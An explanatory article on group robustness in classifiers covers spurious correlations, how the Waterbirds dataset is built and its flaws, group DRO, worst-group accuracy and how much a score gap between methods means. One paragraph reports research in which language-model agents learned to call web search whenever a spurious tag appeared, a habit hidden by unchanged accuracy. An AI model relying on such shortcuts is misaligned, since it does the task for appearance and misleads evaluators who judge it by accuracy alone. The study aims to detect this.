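# Group robustness in classification: groups defined by label and spurious attribute, and worst-group accuracy

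## What goes wrong when a classifier is judged by its average accuracy?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "waterbird" or "landbird". People usually judge it by its average accuracy, the share of examples it gets right. Group robustness research studies classifiers that have high average accuracy but fail on some small, recognisable part of their data. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) formulated the problem as most later work does. In its best-known example, a network classified 97.3% of bird photographs correctly on average, but only 60.0% of those showing a waterbird against a land background.

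### Learning from examples

Each example pairs an input x with a label y, the class that the model must predict. A neural network with parameters θ, which may number in the millions, maps x to a prediction, and a loss function ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the label. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability and grows without limit as that probability falls to zero. Training by gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

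The standard recipe is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM: look for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the N training examples,

(1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Average accuracy gives every example equal weight. Relying on it also assumes, as Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, that the data the model is used on follows the same distribution as its training data.

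Developers split their data into training, validation and test sets. They fit θ on the training set. On the validation set they compare candidate models and choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that gradient descent does not adjust, such as its step size or when to stop. They use the test set only at the end, to compute the reported score. A large network can classify its training set perfectly and do much worse on the test set. Methods for countering this are called regularisation. A common one adds a penalty λ·Ω(θ) on large parameter values to the loss, where λ is a hyperparameter. Stopping training early has a similar effect.

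Researchers in this field seldom train a network from scratch. Instead, they fine-tune a network that was pretrained on a large general dataset, continuing its training on the smaller dataset for their task. For images, they usually start from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network pretrained on the ImageNet photograph collection. For text, they have usually started from BERT, a language network pretrained on a large body of unlabelled writing. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) still starts from a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the bird benchmark, and reports worst-group accuracy beside the average.

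### Spurious correlations

Waterbirds tend to appear over water and landbirds over land, so a network can use either the bird or the background to classify them. The bird is the core feature, the part of the image that determines the label regardless of what else is there. The background is a spurious attribute because it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't determine it. A duck in a forest is still a waterbird. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and uses "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. By this definition, which features are spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the core feature and the bird would be the spurious attribute.

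Some of these correlations exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water. Others come from the way people collected the data. In the survey's example, if every waterbird picture in a dataset had a photographer's signature, the signature would predict the label only in that dataset.

In the standard text example, the spurious correlation arose when the data was collected. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (the label "neutral"). The makers of two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that workers often used negation, a quick way to contradict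 a sentence, so words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. For example, the contradicting hypothesis for a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks was that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

To test how much such habits could help a model, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on the premise, yet the classifier labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, where always guessing the most common label gives about 35%. It used cues such as negation, vague words and sentence length. The problem lies in the proportions of the training data rather than in any single sentence pair. An entailed hypothesis can contain "no", but few in the training data do. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports 1,521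 entailed pairs with negation out of 206,175 pairs in one common split of MultiNLI. Although this is the smallest group, standard models tend to do worst on neutral pairs with negation.

Much larger models also have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of spurious correlation from questions about real images, and the best of 15 then-current vision-language models answered 37.1% of the resulting test correctly. The test was built from questions that GPT-4o, a strong model, had answered incorrectly, so the figure measures how hard the selected cases are, not how often they occur.

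### Why a low average loss goes with the cue

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds training set by pasting birds onto chosen backgrounds, with the background matching the bird in 95% of the images in each class. A classifier that uses only the background is therefore right on 95% of the data but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The average loss weights each group's loss by its share of the data, which can be tiny. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues in *Just Train Twice*. Misclassifying 40% of them lowers average accuracy by about half a percentage point.

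That explains why ERM gains so little from fixing the rare groups. It does not fully explain why a model uses the background at all, since a model that used only the bird could in principle score 100%. Earlier explanations suggested that the core feature is noisy, so the spurious cue supplies information it lacks, or that the cue is simpler to learn. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) removed both conditions and found that models still relied on the cue.

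Their example is cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand. Let the label y be +1 or −1. The core feature always equals y. The cue equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. A linear classifier gives each of the two features a weight and starts with both weights at zero. At that point every example has the same loss, so the first training step moves the weights along the average of y times the input. For the core feature that average is 1. For the cue it is

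p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is zero when there is no correlation and 0.9 when p = 0.95. After one step the cue has nine-tenths of the weight of the core feature. The classifier still gets all four kinds of example right, but with weights of 1 and 0.9 it gets a cow on grass right by a margin of 1.9 and a cow on sand by a margin of 0.1, and a slightly unclear cow is enough to tip the second case into error. Later steps do correct the imbalance. They do so very slowly, because the gradients shrink as the fit improves: the cue's weight relative to the core feature's falls only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time.

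Nagarajan and colleagues tested this on neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a cue that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they duplicated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large. The duplicates contained nothing new to fit, yet networks trained on this set relied on the cue more than networks trained on the balanced one. Real image data further encourages reliance on the cue, because fitting more examples through the core feature alone takes larger weights. Using the cue to fit the majority, and the core feature to fit the few remaining examples, keeps the weights smaller.

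The newest theory covers a case where the cue is easier to learn than the true rule. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a two-layer network whose label depends on whether two input coordinates differ, so neither coordinate predicts the label alone. A third coordinate agrees with the label except in a small fraction λ of cases. They proved that the network learns the third coordinate first, and exponentially fast. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where the cue holds and to 0 on those where it fails, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the cue were absent. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero, a harsher condition than in Waterbirds, where the cue fails in a fixed 5% of cases. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network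 eventually learns the true rule but also retains the cue.

### The setting

Sagawa and colleagues formalized the problem with average accuracy as a task. The training data are triples (x, y, g), where the group g = (y, a) contains all examples with label y and spurious attribute value a. For example, if the label is one of two kinds of bird and the spurious attribute is one of two kinds of background, there are four groups. The learner knows g for every training example and may use it. At test time the model must predict y from x alone, though whoever scores the model still needs g to compute the group accuracies. The goal is high accuracy on every group without much loss of average accuracy. The measure of success is worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any group.

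The bird classifier's performance looks quite different by this measure. The slides for the conference talk *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* break down the classifier's errors by group, and Liu and colleagues did the same a year later for their own bird classifier. Both models were trained with ERM.

| Group | Accuracy, 2020 model | Accuracy, 2021 model |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 95% | 96.3% |
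| Waterbird on land (minority) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 79% | 73.3% |
| Landbird on land (majority) | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Average, weighted by share of training data | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The two averages agree to within a tenth of a point, while the worst-group accuracies differ by more than twelve points. The 60.0% figure therefore comes from one way of training and tuning ERM and doesn't represent its worst-group accuracy in general. Liu and colleagues chose their hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The averages are high partly because of how the groups are weighted. If each group counted equally, the 2020 model would average about 83%.

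*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same setting to language-model agents that can call a web search or a Python interpreter. During training, the researchers attached a tag resembling a web-index entry to every factual question and to no mathematics question. They then added the tag to school mathematics problems, where a search is no help. The agent searched on 40.1% of the problems with the tag and 0.9% without it, but its accuracy barely changed, from 84.4% without the tag to 83.0% with it. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore have missed the habit. In the reverse experiment, tags meant to suggest Python had little effect. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited progress on the mathematics task, since it picked up a shortcut only to the tool it had learned to use well.

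### Origin and predecessors

Some papers date the setting to 2019 and others to 2020. Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang posted the work as a preprint in 2019, under the longer title used on the slides, and published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020 as *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks*. Yang and colleagues cite 2019. Nagarajan and colleagues cite "2020a", because Sagawa was also first author of another paper on spurious correlations that year.

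The titles refer to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), an older idea. DRO minimises the loss on the worst distribution within a chosen set around the training distribution, rather than on the training distribution itself. In group DRO, the distributions in this set differ only in the proportions of the groups, so the model has to do well on whichever group has the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues cite two earlier uses of group DRO.

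They credit Hu and colleagues, who published at a conference in 2018, with group DRO for label shift, a change in how common each label is. The original proposal also let users group data by sub-category, or by the time and place of collection. It started from a negative result about DRO without groups, in which an imagined adversary may shift weight freely between single examples, within a budget. When the loss is simply right or wrong, the adversary moves weight onto the errors, so a classifier that makes more errors has a worse worst case. Ranking classifiers by their worst case is then essentially the same as ranking them by ordinary error. The experiments support this. On a census dataset called Adult, ERM had an ordinary error of 15.3% and an error of 30.4% under the worst mix of labels. Free-form DRO had errors of 15.4% and 30.4%. Tying the weights together by group lowered the worst-case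 error to 19.1% but raised the ordinary error to 18.7%.

The other predecessor, *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019), deals with shifts between sources of text. It measures language models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next word under the model's predictions, so lower is better. A model trained on Yelp restaurant reviews had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews, while one trained on a mixture of 10% reviews and 90% news had 43. Oren and colleagues sorted the training sentences into ten topics by automatic clustering and minimised the loss under the worst mixture of topics, with a limit on how far any topic could exceed its training share. On the same training data, this gave a perplexity on reviews 5.5 points lower than ordinary training did.

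Oren and colleagues ran into two problems that matter for every later use of groups. When they stopped grouping sentences by topic and instead trained for the worst case over any large enough set of sentences, perplexity rose above 80, because that set could consist entirely of garbled sentences that no real source would produce. When they compared topics by raw loss, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews however good the model is. They had to subtract an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty before comparing them.

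Hu's experiments used linear models, and Oren's used language models, where fitting one topic better tends to worsen the fit to another. Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to large image and text classifiers that can fit every training example, and they defined groups partly by the spurious attribute.

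## How is the Waterbirds dataset built, and how reliable are its scores?

The two bird classifiers compared above were trained and tested on Waterbirds, a set of 11,788 composite images. Sagawa and colleagues made the images, so they could choose how often each kind of bird appears on each background.

### From bird photographs to four groups

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 species. Each photograph comes with a species label and a segmentation mask that marks the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues sorted the species into waterbirds and landbirds. Their waterbirds are seabirds (albatrosses, auklets, cormorants, frigatebirds, fulmars, gulls, jaegers, kittiwakes, pelicans, puffins and terns) and waterfowl (gadwalls, grebes, mallards, mergansers, guillemots and the Pacific loon). Every other species is a landbird.

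They then cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a collection of scene photographs. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo forests and broadleaf forests. In the training set, they kept the 95% match between bird and background described earlier. Each bird appears only once, so the four groups have no birds in common.

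The Waterbirds test set uses the photographs that the makers of CUB reserved for testing. The validation set is a random 20% of the remaining photographs. *ExMap* (2024) gives the size of each group, and *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) gives the same totals for the copy that Stanford distributes.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Validation images | Test images |
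|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 100% | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Both classes follow the 95% rule, but landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one, so a land background predicts the class better than a water background does. In the training set, 98.4% of the images with a land background show a landbird, but only 85.2% of those with a water background show a waterbird. For a waterbird on land, both the background and the class proportions favor the wrong class, which probably explains why this was the worst group for both of the earlier classifiers.

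The two minority groups have only 240 training images in total, but worst-group accuracy depends heavily on them. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) found that removing these images from training lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4%. Group DRO's fell from 82.2% to 27.6%, since it can't give more weight to a group that has no examples.

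### Why the test set has different proportions

In the validation and test sets, half of each class is on land and half on water. Sagawa and colleagues chose this split to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely. If the test set had kept the 95% rule, only about 64 of its 1,284 waterbirds would be on land, instead of 642. They could choose the split only because they were generating the images, whereas in a dataset of ordinary photographs, the rare groups are as rare in the test set as in the rest of the data. The Waterbirds test groups still differ in size because landbirds make up 78% of the test set.

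The even spread creates a problem for average accuracy. A plain average over the test images describes a world in which half of all waterbirds live in forests, which isn't the distribution that the model was trained on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compute the accuracy on each group and weight it by the group's share of the training set:

average accuracy = Σ_g (n_g / N) · accuracy_g,

where n_g is the number of training images in group g and N is 4,795.

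The 2020 classifier's average accuracy is 97.3% when the groups are weighted by their training shares, but the same predictions average 86.7% when the groups are weighted by their test shares.

Roder and Schweighofer report plain test accuracy instead of reweighting by the groups' training shares, because in some of their experiments the training and test sets contain different groups, so those shares make no sense as weights. Their ERM model's average of 93.6% is therefore not directly comparable to the usual 97%, which is reweighted. The choice of average can also change which method scores higher. Group DRO beats ERM by 94.8% to 93.6% in their plain averages, but ERM beats group DRO by 97.0% to 93.5% in the reweighted averages of Sagawa and colleagues. The two teams also tuned their models differently, so the weights may not be the whole reason for the reversal. Still, comparing averages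 between papers requires checking how each one was computed.

Sagawa and colleagues stress that the Waterbirds validation set does not have the same skew as the training set. Developers normally split their available data at random, which gives both sets the same skew. Sagawa and colleagues wanted to compare training methods under a stable choice of hyperparameters, and they warn that tuning for worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

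Under the 95% rule, only about 13 of the 266 validation waterbirds would be on land. Each would change the group's accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, so a single bird could decide which of two settings is chosen. The actual validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so each changes the accuracy by about 0.75 points. Someone who applies the same methods to their own data, with few examples of the rare group in the validation set, will probably choose settings less well than researchers do on Waterbirds.

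### Published counts that disagree

Two papers give group sizes that conflict with the table above. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) has the right four numbers but swaps the two classes and the two backgrounds. It lists 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water, where the dataset has 3,498 landbirds on land and 56 waterbirds on land. Its table implies that 77% of the training images show waterbirds, when the true share is 23%. If the error is only in the table, the paper's worst-group accuracies are unaffected, since the lowest of the four accuracies is the same whatever the groups are called.

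The other discrepancy is a real difference in the data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,486 landbirds on land and 1,069 waterbirds on water in the training set, with the usual 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Its validation set has 898 landbirds on land, 47 landbirds on water, 241 waterbirds on water and 13 waterbirds on land.

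Holstege and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they seem to have used the same bird photographs, since the training and validation sets together contain 4,615 landbirds and 1,379 waterbirds in both versions. They seem to have set aside a different random 20% for validation and applied the 95% rule to that part too. This would have been easy to do, because Sagawa and colleagues published the scripts that generate the dataset.

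The skewed version is closer to what a developer would have in practice, but it makes some scores hard to compare. One method Holstege and colleagues test, Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only the last layer of a network, using validation images drawn in equal numbers from each group. The skewed version has only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample can have at most 52 images, compared with 532 from the standard validation set.

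### How large a gap between two methods means something?

A worst-group accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of images. Suppose a model would correctly classify a fraction p of all the images that could belong to a group, and the test set contains n of them. The measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

Sagawa and colleagues published this figure for their main comparison. Group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and ERM had 63.7% with 1.9. (This ERM score is higher than the earlier 60.0% because they searched more hyperparameters.) Solving the formula for n gives

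0.914 × 0.086 / 0.011² ≈ 650 and 0.637 × 0.363 / 0.019² ≈ 641.

The two results differ only because the published deviations are rounded. A group of 642 images, the number of test waterbirds on each background, reproduces both.

When two methods have independent errors and similar accuracy, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is √2 times that of one score. A gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least about twice its standard deviation. The next table applies this to a group of 642 test images. Its last two columns give the standard deviation for waterbirds on land in the standard validation set and in the skewed one.

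| True accuracy on the group | Standard deviation, 642 test images | Gap needed between two methods | Standard deviation, 133 validation images | Standard deviation, 13 validation images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.9 points | 5.4 points | 4.2 points | 13.6 points |
| 80% | 1.6 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 8.3 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 6.0 |

By this measure, group DRO's 27.7-point lead over ERM is far larger than chance would explain. Its lead over a simpler method, training on equal numbers of examples from each group, is less certain. Sagawa and colleagues found that this method reached 88.0%, 3.4 points behind group DRO, and that gap is almost exactly twice its standard deviation.

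The required gaps in the table are somewhat too strict, because researchers test all their methods on the same images, and two methods tend to fail on the same difficult birds. A comparison between two models depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. A two-point lead on 642 images is a lead of 13 images, which passes the 5% test only if the models disagree in this way on no more than about 43 images. A reader can't tell from the two accuracies alone how many images the models disagree on.

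A smaller effect lowers the measured scores of methods that perform about equally well on all groups. Worst-group accuracy is the minimum of several noisy measurements, so it tends to fall below the true minimum when the groups' accuracies are close together. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on both waterbird groups, the lower of the two measured accuracies will on average be about 0.7 points below 90%. The effect is very small for a model with one clearly worst group, such as a typical ERM model.

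Scores also vary between training runs, because a network trained twice with the same settings but a different random order of examples gives different results. Idrissi and colleagues ran every configuration five times. On Waterbirds, the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy between runs ranged from 0.2 to 3.4 points, depending on the method. Group DRO had the largest deviation, 3.4 points, with a mean of 87.1%. Discarding examples until all groups were the same size gave a mean of 89.1% with a deviation of 1.1 points, and sampling the groups equally gave 87.6% with a deviation of 1.6 points. The differences among these three methods were not statistically significant.

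Every run is tested on the same 642 birds, so a small deviation between runs does not make a score precise. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports 90.8 ± 0.2% for its extension of group DRO and 90.6 ± 0.2% for group DRO itself. Its table marks the first figure as the best result, although the difference is about one test image.

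Scores for the same method vary much more between papers than either kind of noise would explain. On the original labels, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 91.4% in Sagawa et al., 90.6% in Jo et al., 87.1% in Idrissi et al. and 82.2% in Roder and Schweighofer. For ERM, it ranges from 60.0% to 85.5%, with the highest score from Idrissi et al. Much of this variation probably comes from tuning. For instance, Roder and Schweighofer used plain validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, while the other three papers used worst-group accuracy.

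When worst-group accuracies are near 90%, a gap of less than about three points is best treated as a tie unless the researchers compared the models image by image. A gap of four or five points is good evidence that one method is better if the same team tuned both in the same way and trained each several times. Even a ten-point gap between scores from different papers may reflect only differences in tuning.

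### Mislabelled species and extra birds

Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, found that some landbirds in the dataset are labeled as waterbirds, and attributed the error to similar species names. Jo and colleagues identify the mislabeled species as the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark, whose names all contain the letters "tern". The mistake most likely came from a program that searched the species names for "tern" and picked up these landbirds along with the real terns.

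The error affects only three of 200 species, but all three are labelled as waterbirds, the smaller class. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so if these species are typical, about 87 test images have the wrong label. Half of them have land backgrounds, and they make up roughly 7% of the 642 images labelled as waterbirds on land. A classifier that recognised every bird perfectly would therefore score only about 93% on this group. Group DRO's 91.4% is already close to that.

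The training set also has about 70 mislabelled birds, and a network could in principle score higher by learning their wrong labels, but only three or four of them are on land. A meadowlark in a forest looks like thousands of correctly labelled landbirds in forests, so the network will tend to call it a landbird and be marked wrong. The mislabelling therefore lowers scores mainly for waterbirds on land, the group that most often determines worst-group accuracy.

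Results on corrected labels fit this estimate. Jo and colleagues report that group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 94.1% with the three species relabelled, compared with 90.6% on the original labels. They had noticed that group DRO unexpectedly scored higher on a deliberately harder version of the dataset, which had correct labels, than on the original. The 3.5-point improvement from relabelling is slightly more than sampling error would explain and larger than most differences between the leading methods.

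Taghanaki and colleagues also found that some of the Places photographs already had birds in them, so an image labelled "landbird" might show both a landbird and a waterbird. They removed such images by hand and published the cleaned dataset. Their ERM model had a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% on it, which they compare with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues published for the original.

We can't safely credit much of that 20-point rise to the cleaning, because Taghanaki and colleagues compared their own training run with someone else's, and other teams have reached 72.6%, 74.9% and 85.5% with ERM on uncorrected data. The group DRO score that Taghanaki and colleagues report on the cleaned data, 89.3% with a spread of 3.1 points, is also no better than the published scores on the original. The comparison by Jo and colleagues is more informative about the labels, because both of its figures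 are for group DRO and come from one paper with one rule for choosing models.

Waterbirds has at least two corrected versions. Taghanaki and colleagues fixed the labels and removed images, while Jo and colleagues describe only changing labels. The original is also still in use. Roder and Schweighofer list the original group sizes, and the version that Holstege and colleagues used has the original number of waterbirds, so it must still include the pewees, towhees and meadowlarks.

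## Why are groups defined by label and attribute together?

Each group g = (y, a) pairs one label with one attribute value. If Y is the set of labels and A is the set of values that the spurious attribute can take, the number of groups is

m = |Y| × |A|.

Combining label and attribute gives four groups in Waterbirds. Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number, so two labels and five such attributes make 64 groups. Idrissi and colleagues define groups this way, as do Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, where the attribute is called a "domain".

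The reason for including the label in the definition isn't obvious, since someone worried about backgrounds could instead compare a classifier's accuracy on images with land backgrounds to its accuracy on images with water backgrounds.

### A rule that uses only the background

A rule that uses only the background, labeling every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird, would score as follows on the Waterbirds training set.

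| Division | Part of the data | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All images | 4,555 of 4,795 | 95.0% |
| By label | Landbirds | 3,498 of 3,682 | 95.0% |
| By label | Waterbirds | 1,057 of 1,113 | 95.0% |
| By background | Land | 3,498 of 3,554 | 98.4% |
| By background | Water | 1,057 of 1,241 | 85.2% |
| By both | Landbird on land | 3,498 of 3,498 | 100% |
| By both | Landbird on water | 0 of 184 | 0% |
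| By both | Waterbird on water | 1,057 of 1,057 | 100% |
| By both | Waterbird on land | 0 of 56 | 0% |

Dividing the images by label alone can't show whether a classifier recognises the bird itself, because one that did so in 95% of the images in every group would have the same scores on both classes.

Dividing the pictures by background alone is misleading. A classifier that uses only the background scores 98.4% on land and 85.2% on water, and the 13-point difference could be mistaken for trouble with pictures of water, perhaps because of glare. A classifier that used only the bird and really had that trouble could get the same two scores, but its worst-group accuracy would be about 85% instead of zero. The background classifier scores 98.4% on land even though it gets all 56 waterbirds there wrong.

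Only the joint division exposes the rule. The accuracy on any larger part of the data is a weighted average of the accuracies on the groups inside it. For images on land, this is

(3,498 / 3,554) × 100% + (56 / 3,554) × 0% = 98.4%.

Waterbirds make up 1.6% of the images on land, so misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy on those images by only 1.6 points. Accuracy on a label or a background is a weighted average of the accuracies on its joint groups, so the lowest accuracy over the joint groups can never be higher than the lowest accuracy over labels or over backgrounds.

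Training needs the joint groups too. Methods such as group DRO change the weight of whole groups but leave the mixture inside each group as it is. If the groups are the two backgrounds, waterbirds remain 85.2% of the images on water and 1.6% of those on land, so the background is still a good predictor of the label under any weights. If the groups are the two labels, 95% of waterbirds remain on water and 95% of landbirds on land. With the four joint groups, each can get a quarter of the total weight. Waterbirds then have half of the weight on each background, and the background no longer helps to predict the label.

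### The groups of the other standard datasets

Three other datasets appear in most papers on the subject. They differ greatly in how strongly the label and the attribute go together. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, measure this by normalised mutual information,

2 · I(Y; A) / (H(Y) + H(A)),

where H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain a quantity is, and I is the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the attribute. The result is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The last column of the table applies this formula to the training counts.

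| Dataset | Labels | Attribute values | Groups | Smallest group in the training set | Strength of association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, landbird | water, land | 4 | 56 of 4,795 (waterbirds on land) | 0.67 |
| CelebA | blond, not blond | male, female | 4 | 1,387 of 162,770 (blond men) | 0.11 |
| MultiNLI | entailment, neutral, contradiction | negation, no negation | 6 | 1,521 of 206,175 (entailment with negation) | 0.04 |
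| CivilComments, coarse version | toxic, not toxic | mentions an identity, mentions none | 4 | 12,731 of 269,038 (toxic, no identity) | 0.02 |

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no annotations of many traits. Sagawa and colleagues used "blond hair" as the label and "male" as the spurious attribute. Their other hair colour, "dark", includes everything that isn't blond. According to counts by Idrissi and colleagues, 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men are blond.

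A rule that used only gender would do badly here, unlike the background rule on Waterbirds. Labeling every woman blond and every man not blond is correct for 55.1% of the training images, while labeling everyone not blond is correct for 85.1%. Gender helps a network only when combined with hair color. For example, the network could label an ambiguous shade blond on a woman but not on a man.

In MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, the attribute is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Of the pairs with one of these words, 76.1% are contradictions, compared with 30.0% of the rest. Only 7% of all pairs contain such a word, so the overall association is weak. The list omits "not", so the earlier sentence about the woman who "is not taking money" for her bamboo sticks would be in the no-negation group. Idrissi and colleagues kept this short list to make their results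 comparable with earlier ones.

In the CivilComments dataset, human raters judged whether comments on online articles were toxic. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of datasets with realistic distribution shifts, records whether each comment mentions any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Classifiers can wrongly learn to treat such a mention as a sign of toxicity.

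Crossing all eight attributes with the label would give 2⁸ × 2 = 512 groups, many of them tiny or empty. *WILDS* instead pairs each identity with each label, which makes 16 groups, and takes the lowest accuracy among them. These groups overlap, since a comment about a Black woman belongs to the groups for "Black" and "female". They also leave out comments that mention no identity.

The coarse version merges the eight attributes into one, which records whether a comment mentions any of the identities. Of the comments that do, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. Idrissi and colleagues used this version to train group DRO. However, scoring with it can hide a failure on a single identity. If 5% of the non-toxic comments that mention an identity were about Muslims, a classifier could label them all toxic and still score 95% on that group. Park and colleagues list the two versions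 as separate datasets, with smallest groups of 1,003 and 12,731 comments, so worst-group accuracies on the two shouldn't be compared.

### Dividing by the label or the attribute alone

In *Change is Hard*, Yang and colleagues point out that the choice of groups determines which problem a study addresses. Groups defined by label alone are used to study class imbalance, in which a model neglects rare classes. Accuracy on each label is enough to reveal this. For example, a classifier that always answered "landbird" would be right on 76.8% of the Waterbirds training set but on none of the waterbirds.

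Minimax fairness defines groups by attribute alone, such as demographic groups, and aims to make the highest error of any group as low as possible. This can miss a failure that affects only one label. Suppose 10% of the patients in every demographic group have a disease, and a model never detects it in one group. The model could still be right about 90% of that group's patients.

*WILDS* divides some of its other datasets by attribute alone because the aim there is even performance rather than removing one suspected cue. In FMoW, a model assigns satellite images to 62 categories of building or land use, and its score is its accuracy on the worst of five world regions. There are far fewer images from Africa than from the Americas. Grouping by category and region together would create 62 × 5 = 310 groups, many with few images. But when groups are defined by region alone, a model could fail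 to recognise schools in Africa without its African accuracy falling much, if it did well on the other 61 categories.

Defining groups by label and attribute together is sometimes impossible or impractical. In the PovertyMap dataset, a model predicts a wealth index, which is a continuous number, so there is no short list of labels to pair with an attribute. The score is the lower of two correlations between predicted and true wealth, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. In the Amazon dataset, a model predicts star ratings, and each reviewer is a group. The score is the 10th-percentile accuracy across reviewers instead of the lowest accuracy, presumably because the lowest of so many accuracies, each measured on a small sample, would depend mostly on chance.

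### Who decides that an attribute is spurious?

Training data can show that an attribute is correlated with the label, but not that the attribute is spurious. Suppose the attribute in Waterbirds were webbed feet instead of the background, with the same counts in all four groups. The association would still be 0.67, and the rule "webbed feet mean waterbird" would still be right 95% of the time. But most people would want a classifier to use the feet, because waterbirds have them wherever they are photographed.

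*Change is Hard* defines a spurious correlation as one that holds in the training data but not in the test data, once the core features are taken into account. Nobody can check this from the training data, so someone has to judge whether the correlation might fail in use. Sagawa and colleagues accordingly describe their groups as a way of using "prior knowledge of spurious correlations". The strength of the association is a poor guide to this judgement, since negation in MultiNLI has an association of only 0.04 with the label, but relying on it produces large errors in some groups.

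The judgement can be difficult even for experts. In RxRx1, another *WILDS* dataset, a model must use a microscope image to recognise which genetic treatment a cell received. Biologists run such experiments in batches, and small differences between batches affect the images whatever the treatment. Some of these effects can resemble those of a treatment. For example, a more concentrated growth medium can make cells multiply, and so can greater activity of the genes that control growth. A model that ignored everything related to the batch would therefore lose some of the biology it was supposed to detect.

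Group DRO with one group per experiment reached 23.0% accuracy on new batches, compared with 29.9% for ERM. Testing on new batches is harder than testing under a group shift, because the test batches were absent from the training data. The benchmark's documentation suggests that differences in cell type between experiments added to the difficulty.

After choosing the attribute, someone still has to record its value for each example. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that these attribute labels often don't exist, so group DRO often requires manual labelling or a tool that discovers the groups.

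### When the groups are only roughly right

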